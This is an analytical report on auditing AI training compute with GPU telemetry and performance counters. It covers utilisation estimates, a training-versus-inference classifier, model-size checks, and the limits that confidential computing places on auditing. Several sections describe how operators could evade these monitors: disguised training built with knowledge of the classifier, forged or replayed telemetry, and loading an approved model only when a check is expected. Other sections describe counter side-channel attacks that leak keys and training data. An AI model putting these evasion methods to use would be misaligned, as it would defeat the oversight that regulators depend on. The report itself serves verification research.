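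The paper's headline accuracy of two percentage points applies to the corrected figures. An auditor monitoring a cluster would have only uncorrected figures, because the correction requires a separate profiling run for each matrix shape. Uncorrected OFU was still within five percentage points in at least 86% of tests for every combination, and it was usually too high.

### The comparison with 608 training jobs

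Real training jobs also exchange data, wait for storage and run many kinds of operations. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. All used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, and DCGM supplied readings every 30 seconds.

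MFU and OFU had almost identical averages, 25.1% and 25.0%, but agreed much less closely on individual jobs. Their correlation across jobs was 0.53, and the two figures for a job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the mean value. They were within ten points of each other for 79.4% of jobs and more than 20 points apart for 6.7%.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean reported MFU | Mean difference from OFU (points) | Difference as a share of MFU |
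|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
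| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that jobs with at least 768 GPUs differed by less than five points, which is encouraging for auditors, who care most about large runs. But some of the large jobs had low utilisation, which makes a small difference in points easier to achieve. Dividing by MFU, as in the last column, gives differences of 2–12% for these jobs. The 64-GPU jobs also agreed better than the 256-GPU jobs, so size does not fully explain the differences. The 16-GPU jobs all differed by about 12 points, which suggests a common cause, but the paper does not identify one.

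The researchers investigated the jobs with the largest differences and found two mistakes in Megatron-LM's FLOP formulas. Without the 82 affected jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 608 jobs, but the figure applies only to the remaining 526. Of those, 16.7% still had differences of more than ten points.

The clearest example was a 288-GPU job training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. To save computation, the model reduced the data for each token from 2,048 values to 512 before passing it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula calculated the experts' work as if they still received 2,048 values, which overstated the FLOP about threefold. The software reported an MFU of 54.27%, apparently one of the best in the fleet, while OFU was 25.58%. After the researchers corrected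 the formula, MFU fell to 18.45%.

The correction left a gap of about seven points, which the paper does not explain. The counters still measured 39% more tensor work than the corrected formula predicted. Padding probably accounts for some of the gap, because the experts' matrices had a dimension of only 512, and padding wastes a larger share of the arithmetic on small matrices. Recomputation may also contribute. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and run the forward pass again when they need them, and MFU formulas often leave out this repeated work.

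Recomputation explained a similar gap in another of the paper's jobs, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for generating video. MFU rose from 26% to 33%, close to the OFU of 34%, after the researchers counted the repeated forward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the FLOP of a training step. If the 288-GPU job also did this, its corrected MFU would be about 24.6%, and padding could easily account for the rest of the gap. The paper doesn't say whether it did, so another mistake in the formula or an error in OFU remains possible.

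This matters for an auditor because MFU and OFU answer different questions. MFU concerns the arithmetic that the model needed, while OFU includes padding, repetition and anything else the tensor cores did. A gap of 39% may be entirely legitimate. On the other hand, the company's own formula was wrong by a factor of three without anyone intending to deceive, and two hardware readings were enough to expose it. **Counters look more useful for catching large errors in reported compute than for confirming a report to within a few per cent.**

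Pedersen and colleagues go further and conclude that large differences consistently came from faulty formulas. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence from the matrix tests. They looked for mistakes where OFU and MFU disagreed most, so they could have missed mistakes in jobs where the two agreed. They also removed the disagreements they could explain, which was bound to improve the correlation. The researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes the chips, the counters and Megatron-LM. Outsiders could repeat most of the matrix tests with public software, but the production jobs belong to NVIDIA.

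A later training run supports the method under better conditions. It used 6,144 GB200 GPUs and a mixture of 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats for 711 hours. Moment by moment, OFU and MFU had a correlation of 0.718. Averaging both over each of the run's 174 jobs cancelled out the short-term noise and raised the correlation to 0.977. The engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit numbers alone to look for faults. The chips did about as many FLOP per second as before, but OFU and MFU both rose because the peak for 16-bit numbers is lower. An auditor who saw only OFU could have mistaken the rise for an increase in computation.

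### Why profilers are slow and telemetry is not

Nsight Compute has to rerun a program to collect many counts because counter registers are scarce. Wang and colleagues found 2,785 events that software can select on an H100, but a program running on the chip can read only eight counter registers. Four count events in one quarter of a multiprocessor, and the other four count events across the whole multiprocessor. Collecting 40 multiprocessor-wide events, four per run, would therefore take at least ten runs. Each run also has to start from the same data so that the counts describe the same computation. Rerunning is practical for a multiplication that lasts a millisecond but not for a month of training.

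DCGM and NVML avoid the repetition by offering a small selection of metrics. NVML's newer performance metrics, which NVIDIA calls GPM, are available from the H100's generation onwards. The software samples the running counters twice and calculates the metrics from the difference. The chip keeps counting between samples, so the GPU program can run at normal speed. NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* states that samples should be more than 100 milliseconds apart because the chip refreshes them only that often. Wassermann and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, saw no interference when they used these metrics alongside DCGM and NVIDIA's profilers. Pedersen and colleagues describe the overhead of DCGM's counters as negligible but report no measurement.

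Lightweight telemetry gives less detail. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a matrix multiplication kept 50 multiprocessors busy 1.8 times as long as another 14, a difference that an average over the chip would hide. This loss of detail matters less to an auditor who wants the total amount of computation than to a programmer looking for a bottleneck.

In January 2026, Wassermann and colleagues presented a test of the light metrics against Nsight Compute. They ran a chemistry program, a standard supercomputing benchmark and a set of scientific applications on single GPUs, mostly for at least two hours each. The light metrics at first appeared inaccurate. Multiprocessor utilisation, the share of cycles in which a multiprocessor had work, differed from Nsight Compute's figure by 28.35 percentage points on average. Occupancy, the share of a multiprocessor's capacity for parallel work that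 was in use, differed by 8.74 points.

Most of the difference came from the cycles that each tool included. Nsight Compute measures only while a GPU program is running, whereas the NVML figure covers the whole interval, idle time included. An idle GPU also lowers its clock, so a second of idling contains fewer cycles than a second of work. The researchers corrected for both effects with clock readings that they collected at the same time. In their worked example, the raw utilisation is 30%, a program runs for 60% of the time, and the clock averages 1,634.5 MHz overall and 1,850 MHz while a program is running. The corrected value is

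(1,634.5 × 0.30) ÷ (1,850 × 0.60) = 44%

With this correction, the average differences from Nsight Compute fell to 2.31 points for utilisation and 0.95 for occupancy. Both tools come from NVIDIA and read the same chip, so the test could not reveal a fault in the counters themselves. But the test was done outside NVIDIA, and it shows that the light metrics can come close to the detailed ones when the user knows what each percentage covers.

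The changing clock affects OFU too. Suppose an H100 spends half of a 30-second interval at 50% tensor activity and 1,830 MHz, and the other half idle at 345 MHz. Its true utilisation is 25%. Most of the cycles fall in the busy half, so the average tensor activity is 42%. If the clock snapshot comes from the busy half, OFU is 42%, and if it comes from the idle half, OFU is 8%. Over many intervals, the readings average out to the correct 25%, but an average of only a few could be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues tested clock sampling only on chips that were busy throughout.

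Wassermann and colleagues judged one reading a minute sufficient for jobs that last two hours and are inactive for at most 20% of the time. A long training run would normally meet those conditions. A cluster that serves customers may not, because demand varies during the day. The auditor would then need more frequent readings or a longer measurement period to get an equally reliable average.

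## Experiments on telling training from other work

The company with the 1,000 H100s says it used them only to serve a finished model to customers. An accurate total of the chips' arithmetic cannot show whether this is true. But training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, which may leave a recognisable pattern in a chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari published a detailed test of this idea in June 2026.

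Their classifier receives nine NVML readings once a second. These include memory utilisation and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host, as well as the power, temperature, clock, memory-use and GPU-utilisation figures mentioned earlier. Most of the nine are sensor readings or derived metrics, so the study is better evidence about telemetry in general than about hardware performance counters.

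### Recognising training from its pattern over time

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of roughly 150 programs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the researchers disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, or five GPU-minutes each on average.

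The researchers cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and the spread of each reading. Others describe rhythm, such as how closely the power draw resembles itself five or ten seconds earlier. At one reading a second, the classifier cannot properly resolve a rhythm faster than one cycle every two seconds, so it may not be able to distinguish individual training steps when they are short.

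A random forest then estimates the probability that the window shows training. It consists of 400 decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data and then vote. It was 98.2% accurate, compared with 89.8% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The difference suggests that training shows up in combinations of readings rather than in any single one.

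The classifier needs patterns over time because arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, is not enough to identify training. Training tends to have a high intensity, but so do some other workloads. In a separate experiment, Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on one model of H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. These included image-recognition models working on large batches and language models reading a long prompt, which process many tokens at once, much as training does. The researchers chose the configurations as difficult cases, so the 35% does not indicate how often the confusion would arise in a real data centre.

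*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests a verifier that learns from only one kind of training and measures how far a new power trace lies from that reference. The reference came from training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models, on a single GPU. Training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family, were close to it, while inference and training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the verifier's boundary. Such a verifier could help an auditor confirm a company's claim that a cluster trained a language model. It would be less useful for finding undeclared training, because it can miss unfamiliar kinds of training.

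### New runs, new programs and new chips

The 98.2% figure comes from cross-validation. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, so no run was split between training and testing. Two runs of the same program could still land in different groups, which makes the test easier than an audit of unfamiliar software.

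On new runs of undisguised programs, the paper's classifier was right every time. When the researchers withheld all runs of a program from training, the classifier's accuracy on that program averaged 97.6%. The drop of 2.4 points is modest, but an auditor would constantly meet programs that were not in its training data.

The paper presents the 98.2% figure as a result for undisguised work. But the test covered 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so the figure must also include most of the disguised runs.

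The classifier remained accurate on GPU models it had not been trained on. The researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, for each model in turn. It was 100% accurate on eight of the nine and above 99% on the B200. These scores are mostly better than those from training and testing on a single GPU model, which ranged from 95.1% to 100%. One likely reason is that the training data included many of the same programs running on other chips. The test therefore shows that the classifier works on a new chip, but not necessarily on a new chip running new software.

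The classifiers' performance depended heavily on the range of chips in the training data. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip model stayed above 90% on other data-centre models, but those trained on one consumer model often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as irrelevant to governance because a regulator could collect data from many chip models. That seems reasonable for NVIDIA chips.

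### What a 3% false-positive rate means

The classifier flagged 98.90% of the windows that showed training. It also flagged 3.06% of the windows that did not, which is its false-positive rate. Of all the windows it flagged, 97.39% really showed training. This last figure, the precision, depends on how common training is among the windows:

precision = (0.989 × *s*) ÷ (0.989 × *s* + 0.0306 × (1 − *s*))

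where *s* is the share of windows that show training. In the experiment, training made up more than half of the data. In a fleet that mainly serves customers, it could be rare.

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 GPUs and 1% of them are training at a given moment.

| | GPUs | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 989 |
| Not training | 99,000 | 3,029 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,018 |

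Only 25% of the flags would be correct. If just 0.1% of the GPUs were training, that share would fall to 3%. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but GPUs doing other work so outnumber those training that even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

Even if the company in the example were telling the truth, that error rate would make about 31 of its 1,000 chips look as if they were training at any moment. A day has 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so the auditor would receive about 88,000 false alarms daily.

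An auditor can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring a higher probability from the classifier before raising an alarm, though this would miss some training. The auditor can also ignore scattered flags, since a large training run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks. If each window independently had a 3.06% chance of a false alarm, ten in a row on the same chip would almost never happen.

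But the errors probably aren't random. Longer windows should reduce the effect of momentary noise, yet accuracy hardly rose, from 98.15% with 5-second windows to 98.2–99.0% with windows of 15 to 120 seconds. This suggests that the classifier persistently mistakes certain programs for training. The 3.06% is an average over 537 runs that the researchers selected, while the company may run one serving program on every chip all month. That program's false-positive rate could be close to zero, or so high that the classifier flags most of the cluster every day. The auditor would have to test the program under supervision to find out.

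### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises, tested them against the classifier, and retrained the classifier on the ones that worked. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would perform on a new family, they withheld each family in turn from the training data and tested the classifier on it.

| What the classifier faced | Correctly identified as training |
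|---|---|
| Disguises included in its training data | 100% |
| Unseen disguises on a single GPU | 94% on average, 59–100% by family |
| Unseen disguises spread over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Unseen disguises made with knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% for the two families |

The classifier needed this preparation because the original version, trained only on undisguised work, missed one family entirely and caught fewer than one in five cases of several others. An auditor who relied on accuracy figures from undisguised work would have greatly overestimated the classifier's ability to detect disguised work.

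The test with unseen disguises is fairer, but the same researchers invented all the families of disguise, and later families built on earlier ones. Learning from 19 families may therefore have helped the classifier more with the twentieth than it would with a disguise invented by someone else. The average also counts every family equally, whereas an operator who wanted to hide training would look for the disguise that the classifier detects least often. Among families made without knowledge of the classifier, the lowest detection rate was 59%.

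Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier were much harder to detect. Before retraining, some of them evaded detection 94% of the time. After retraining on one of the two families of these disguises, the classifier still caught only 43% or 87% of the other, depending on which family it was retrained on. Rahman and Tajdari compare this case to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier, and call it a disaster scenario. But they have released their own classifier and invited others to try to defeat it, so anyone can study that version without stealing it. A regulator would need to train its own version on secret data, and an operator could still learn something about it from seeing which jobs were inspected.

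The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging for an auditor, because large-scale training needs many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results to the classifier having learned to recognise the distinctive traffic that training produces over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so if the classifier does respond to it, it must do so indirectly, perhaps because utilisation and power change when chips wait for each other. DCGM can report NVLink throughput, so a monitor that used this reading might do better.

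**All of these results depend on the readings being genuine.** The researchers disguised the work by changing the chip's activity, without falsifying the readings. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant can often meet this condition. For the company in the example, the detection rates would apply only if its chips had the protections that Rahman and Tajdari require: a tamper-resistant read path, signed transmission and verified monitoring software.

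### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari also offer a physical reason to expect that detection will keep working. Training should use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because it includes a backward pass. They argue that an operator can change when this energy is used but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training.

The difficulty is that the auditor sees power over time and not energy per token:

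power = energy per token × tokens per second

Suppose a chip uses 1 joule per token for inference and 3 joules per token for training. It would then draw 600 watts whether it was processing 600 tokens a second for customers or training on 200 tokens a second. The cluster's monthly energy total is as ambiguous as its total FLOP, since serving three trillion tokens would use about as much energy as training on one trillion.

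The factor of three becomes useful if the auditor also has a reliable count of the tokens the company served. If customers' invoices added up to one trillion tokens and the energy used was enough to serve three trillion, the company would have to explain the difference. But those invoices would again come from the company.

Even with a trustworthy count, the comparison would be rough, because the threefold difference applies to arithmetic, and chips also use energy to move data. When a model generates text one token at a time, the chip has to read the weights from memory at every step. If it serves eight customers together, each reading yields eight tokens instead of one. A rise or fall in demand can therefore change the energy per token by more than a factor of three without any training.

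Rahman and Tajdari cite Patel and colleagues, who found in 2023 that inference used less power than training in Microsoft's data centres. But this describes how operators normally run their machines, and an operator with something to hide may run them differently. The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari describe for deployment first decides whether a job is machine learning, and then whether it is training or inference. For the second decision, they removed absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, partly so that an evader could not succeed by imitating the levels typical of inference. That decision depends on the shape and rhythm of the readings, so a good result there does not confirm the energy argument.

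Energy use limits how much training an operator could have hidden. A cluster that used only enough electricity for 10²⁴ FLOP cannot have trained a model that needs 10²⁵. Energy spent on hidden training also can't be used to serve paying customers. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding training would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. This is plausible, but they are extrapolating from experiments on at most eight GPUs at a time, and a state might accept a cost that a company would not.

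### Checking the size of a served model with event counters

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a system presented at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS, uses actual event counts. It addresses the different question of whether a model in service is at least, or at most, as large as claimed. A customer who pays for a large model might want to know that the provider has not substituted a small one. A regulator that limits model size would want to know that a model does not exceed the limit.

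The method relies on the link between a model's dimensions and the work each layer requires. A language model's attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another, begin by multiplying the data by three weight matrices. In the simplest design, with 4,096 values per token, these matrices hold 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, weights. In a 16-bit format they take up about 100 megabytes, which the chip must load from memory. The number of bytes loaded therefore gives some indication of the model's width, and the number of similar multiplications gives some indication of its depth. The paper's accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, compares the bytes the chip loaded with the theoretical values and also collects counts related to FLOP.

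The software then searches for a model that fits the counts but violates the provider's claim. Suppose a provider serves a model with 8 billion weights. If the promised minimum is 6 billion, the search should find no model below 6 billion that fits, and any it found would be a false alarm. If the promised minimum is 10 billion, the search should find a model below 10 billion that fits, because the provider's model is too small. The tests use these same proportions, setting the claimed minimum at 0.75 or 1.25 times the true size, so they do not show whether the method could detect a model that was 10% too small.

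Xu and colleagues tested the minimum on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, using an H100 and two consumer GPUs. Their data for the maximum cover only one honest case and 13 deliberate attempts to defeat the check, all with the same small matrix dimensions.

Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. However, the tests in the code check size limits, and they also cite the paper under a different title. Their figure is therefore not a safe estimate of the size check's error rate.

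The system's reported overhead is 1,200–5,300%, because Nsight Compute needs repeated runs. A request that normally takes one second would take between 13 and 54 seconds. No company could serve customers at that speed, so an auditor could use the method only for occasional checks. Each check could be short, since the tests need just two generated tokens, one of which supplies the counts for verification. But an operator who knew when a check was coming could load the approved model just for that check.

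*Wave* also needs someone trustworthy to collect the counts. In its tests, the party trying to evade the check can rearrange the computation but cannot alter the profiler's counts before they reach the verifier. In a cloud service, the profiler would run on a machine owned by the provider, whose claim the customer wants to check.

### The distance from these tests to a real audit

The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's study had eight GPUs, while the NVIDIA training jobs in the previous section used up to 6,144. Large clusters connect their servers through networks that an eight-GPU machine doesn't have, and their chips spend time waiting for one another, recovering from faults and saving copies of the model. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on such clusters to remain distinctive because of its heavy communication, but experiments on single machines can't test this.

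Another difference is that the runs are short, averaging under three minutes, so the start of the job makes up much of the data. Some of the classifier's features describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds. An auditor who samples a month-long job at random would nearly always miss its start, so those features would be of no use.

The selection of programs also leaves out work that an auditor would often encounter. Rahman and Tajdari name inference for many simultaneous users as a gap, and this is what the company in the example says it was doing. Their list of ordinary training runs also doesn't mention reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates answers and then adjusts its weights according to how well they scored. A single reinforcement learning job therefore alternates between phases that resemble inference and phases that resemble conventional training, so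 a classifier that has to choose between the two labels may correctly give different answers at different moments.

All the chips in the study came from NVIDIA. AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon chips have their own sensors and software, so a classifier would need data from each of them. The classifier transferred well between NVIDIA models, but the nine readings had the same definitions on every chip in the study, so this result does not show that it would work across manufacturers.

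None of these experiments tested forged readings. In a later Manifund funding proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and in the operating system could let an evader insert false telemetry. A more accurate classifier would not help, because even a perfect one would label replayed inference readings as inference. Researchers have therefore begun looking for evidence that does not pass through the operator's software. For example, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measures electrical current with an external probe, and Monfared and colleagues use timing and memory tests.

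## Why confidential computing switches the counters off

Confidential computing mode protects a workload from the machine's operator. Switching it on disables the chip's performance counters, because anyone who can read them can learn something about the workload that the mode should keep secret. An auditor therefore cannot use the mode to protect counter readings from the operator.

### The three settings

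NVIDIA gave the H100 three settings:

- **Off** is normal operation, with the counters available.
- **On** activates the encryption and the firewalls around the GPU's memory, and disables all performance counters.
- **Developer tools** imitates the "on" setting but leaves the counters running, so that programmers can find out why their software is slow.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the developer setting differ. Its early H100 announcement says the security protections are disabled, while the August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur says encryption stays on and only access to the counters changes. In either case, the attestation report shows that the chip is in the developer setting, so a customer's software can refuse to send it any secrets.

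The white paper covers performance counters in a single paragraph. It explains that someone could use them to infer what the device is doing, and that NVIDIA therefore disables them in the full "on" setting. It does not describe a way for a customer to release a few chosen counts to an outside party.

The company with the 1,000 H100s can avoid the conflict. It owns the machines and runs its own model, so an auditor could ask it to leave the mode off. The company might object that the mode protects its customers' prompts from its own administrators. A cloud provider would have a stronger objection, because a tenant with medical records or valuable model weights may refuse to use a machine without it. If a regulator required cloud providers to report their tenants' large training runs, the providers could not use counters to measure the runs of tenants who had the mode on.

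### Which readings remain

NVIDIA's white paper doesn't list which readings remain available, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some evidence. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran their programs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host cannot read it. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still started, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. The usual function for timing GPU work also became unreliable and could return negative durations. Asad and Grunseid still report utilisation and power, so some interface must supply both.

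| Reading | With the mode on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling counters, such as instructions executed | Disabled | NVIDIA's documents, and the tests on B200s |
| Tensor activity | Almost certainly unavailable | Software derives it from a profiling counter |
| GPU utilisation | Readable | Tests on B200s |
| Power | Readable | Tests on B200s |
| Temperature | Probably readable | The white paper leaves "card health" data accessible but does not itemise it |

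Without tensor activity, an auditor cannot calculate OFU, the utilisation estimate that Pedersen and colleagues tested. GPU utilisation is a poor substitute because it shows only that some program was running. It can also mislead in confidential computing mode. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU reporting 100% utilisation while doing less work than normal, and they had to reboot the machine between tests. An auditor can still use power readings to set an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chip did. Some of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier may also remain available, but it is unclear whether enough do for the classifier to work.

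Some readings remain available, but the driver inside the confidential virtual machine belongs to the customer, who could falsify what it reports. The provider, which operates the host, can separately query the GPU through the baseboard management controller. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU limits this route to anonymous information about the card's health. The provider therefore has less data to give an auditor than the customer does.

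### Support for several GPUs

The loss of counters would matter little to auditors if the mode worked on only one GPU at a time, since large models need many. Gu and colleagues could test only a single H100 because their server did not support a multi-GPU configuration. **But the August 2025 white paper lists multi-GPU modes for both Hopper and Blackwell, so claims that NVIDIA's confidential computing lacks them are out of date.**

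On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs in one type of server to a single confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink. On Blackwell, a confidential virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs, and NVLink traffic is encrypted as well. According to the white paper, the full "on" setting disables the counters, but the paper does not specify whether Protected PCIe does too, so an auditor of H100 servers would have to check.

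Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest that the Blackwell mode is practical. Serving a language model with 229 billion weights was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Badly configured serving software could lose 30–40%. Because the mode slows well-configured serving so little, a company could reasonably use it for all its customers. An auditor would then lose the counters on the kind of cluster in the example.

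These modes cover GPUs within one server. The company's 1,000 GPUs would fill 125 eight-GPU servers, and a large training run would have to send data between them over a network. Asad and Grunseid explain why confidential computing mode makes this harder, but they did not measure it.

### What counters have revealed

Security concerns about GPU counters predate confidential computing. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that an ordinary program could use NVIDIA's counters to learn about other programs on the same GPU, including which websites a user visited and the size of a neural network. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators, so operators could still read them.

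NVLink, the interconnect between GPUs, has its own counters, which record figures such as the total number of bytes a GPU has received. *NVBleed* (2025) reports that the pattern of traffic could reveal which application was running on other GPUs. The tests used the P100 and V100, which are several generations older than the H100.

The most serious leaks come from CPUs. In *CounterSEVeillance*, a paper presented in February 2025, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues studied SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. They examined 335 kinds of event and found that the host could observe 228 of them while a protected machine was running. By reading the counters after almost every instruction, they recovered a 4,096-bit RSA signing key from a single signature. This worked for all ten keys they tried, in less than eight minutes each. They could also find a six-digit login code, which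 has a million possible values, in about 31 guesses on average.

Counters can leak a secret only if the program's steps depend on it. Matrix multiplication takes the same steps whatever the numbers are, so a GPU's counters are less likely to reveal individual weights. But they can reveal a model's dimensions, and the byte counts that let *Wave* check a size limit would also help a competitor work out the model's design.

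Recent work suggests that counters can even reveal something about a model's training data. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular text or image was in that data. In *TRANSCOPE*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 290 kinds of event on Intel CPUs running models with 4.4 million to 1.1 billion weights. They report 98% accuracy in distinguishing inputs that resembled the training data from those that did not, even though the running time differed by less than 1.2%. Their explanation is that familiar text tends to use tokens whose entries lie close together in memory, which changes how often the processor has to look up addresses. Intel reproduced the results.

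The accuracy figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers treat text that resembles the training data as if it were in the training data. One of their tests compared *New York Times* articles from before 2019, which might have been in a model's training data, with later ones that could not have been. Later articles also contain new names and subjects, so a difference between the two groups does not prove that the model was trained on any particular article.

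There is less evidence for GPUs. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) describes GhostTrace, a system that identifies training data from GPU counters without seeing the model's outputs. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, GhostTrace works on image models and is less accurate than their own method because GPUs expose fewer counters.

Disabling counters may not close this channel completely. Kalyanapu and colleagues also found that processing unfamiliar inputs took 2.6–4.5% more CPU power per request on all but the smallest model. A GPU in confidential computing mode still reports its power use, but the study measured CPUs, and a GPU's power sensor may not show the same difference.

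### How Intel and AMD treat protected workloads

Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server CPUs, have taken opposite positions on whether the host can see a confidential virtual machine's activity in the counters. Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues report in *TEEcorrelate* that Intel's TDX, the counterpart of AMD's SEV-SNP, swaps the counters whenever a confidential virtual machine starts or stops running, so the host sees none of its activity. AMD has left the counters visible. According to Gast and colleagues, AMD decided that SEV-SNP would not protect against identifying programs through counters, on the grounds that customers usually need to hide their data rather than their code. But the recovered keys show that counters can reveal data as well.

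AMD confirmed the findings in May 2024 and planned to give confidential virtual machines protected counters, which would bring its policy close to Intel's. Neither company's technology hides counters that several processor cores share, such as those for the largest cache.

These policies show that NVIDIA's approach is unusually strict, although they apply to CPUs and do not reveal what AMD's AI accelerators expose. Swapping the counters hides them from the host but can still let the customer use them. NVIDIA's "on" setting disables them for the customer too, so the customer has no counts to give an auditor.

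### Adding delay and noise

Weissteiner and colleagues argue that disabling counters is unnecessary. A host has legitimate uses for them, such as balancing load between machines or detecting an attack launched from inside a protected machine. These uses do not require exact counts after every instruction. Their proposal, TEEcorrelate, would change the processor instead.

First, the host would receive new values only after the protected machine had completed a set number of instructions, one million by default. All events in that window would arrive as one increase, so the host could not tell which instruction caused which event.

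Second, the processor would add a random offset to each count:

reported count = the larger of (true count + random offset) and (previous reported count)

The second term ensures that the reported count never falls. With the recommended settings, the offset is between about −1,024 and +1,024 and is usually much closer to zero. The processor applies each new offset to the true running total, so errors do not build up.

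No processor implements the design, so the researchers estimate its overhead from published instruction timings. Adding noise to six counters would take 954 cycles at the end of each window. If a window of a million instructions takes about a million cycles, the overhead is below 0.1%.

The proposal reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. An attacker would need about 166,000 measurements to tell with 81% confidence whether a count had risen by one. At that rate, the attack on the RSA key would take about 825 days instead of seven minutes, according to the paper's detailed results (its abstract gives 776 days). Doubling the range of the noise would quadruple the number of measurements. But the noise cannot hide a secret that changes a count by thousands, and Weissteiner and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may then offer no protection.

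This weakness would matter a great deal on an AI chip. A multiprocessor at 40% tensor activity executes about 280 million tensor instructions a second, so an error of 1,024 is less than 0.0004% of one second's count. An auditor could still measure the computation almost perfectly, but a competitor could also still read the counts that reveal a model's dimensions, because those run into the millions too. A GPU version would need much longer windows or much more noise to keep a model's design secret, and the researchers have not designed one.

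### Combining readings from many GPUs

Another approach is to publish only the sum of many users' readings. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed such a system for chip makers who want to know how customers use their products. Each participating GPU occasionally measures one of the small programs it runs and sorts the results into a histogram, a table of how often each range of values occurred. It encrypts the histogram and sends it through the anonymity network Tor to an aggregation server. The encryption has a useful property:

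encrypted(*a*) × encrypted(*b*) = encrypted(*a* + *b*)

The server can therefore add up histograms that it cannot read. The chip maker holds the key but receives only the combined result.

McDougall and colleagues measured 154 applications on 32 GPUs and used the data to simulate a fleet of 100,000. In the simulation, the system covered over 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed them by an average of 0.045%. It protects privacy only if the server and the chip maker follow the protocol and don't share information with each other.

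The system hides too much for an audit. Participation is voluntary and anonymous, so a regulator could learn how a population of GPUs was used but not whether one company had trained a model. The regulator could run a separate aggregation for each operator to get that operator's total without seeing the readings of individual chips. But it would then need proof that every declared chip had contributed, and the anonymity network is designed to stop anyone from tracing contributions.

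*Penrose* also groups readings by application, using fingerprints of the sequence of programs that a GPU runs. This might help identify the kind of work. But each fingerprint depends on the exact compiled code, so an operator could make a known training program look unfamiliar by altering its code slightly.

### Releasing only a total

The simplest compromise would be for the chip to keep its counts hidden during a run and release a single total at the end. That total would not reveal how activity varied over time, the size of each layer, or any effect of individual requests. NVIDIA's white paper does not describe such a setting.

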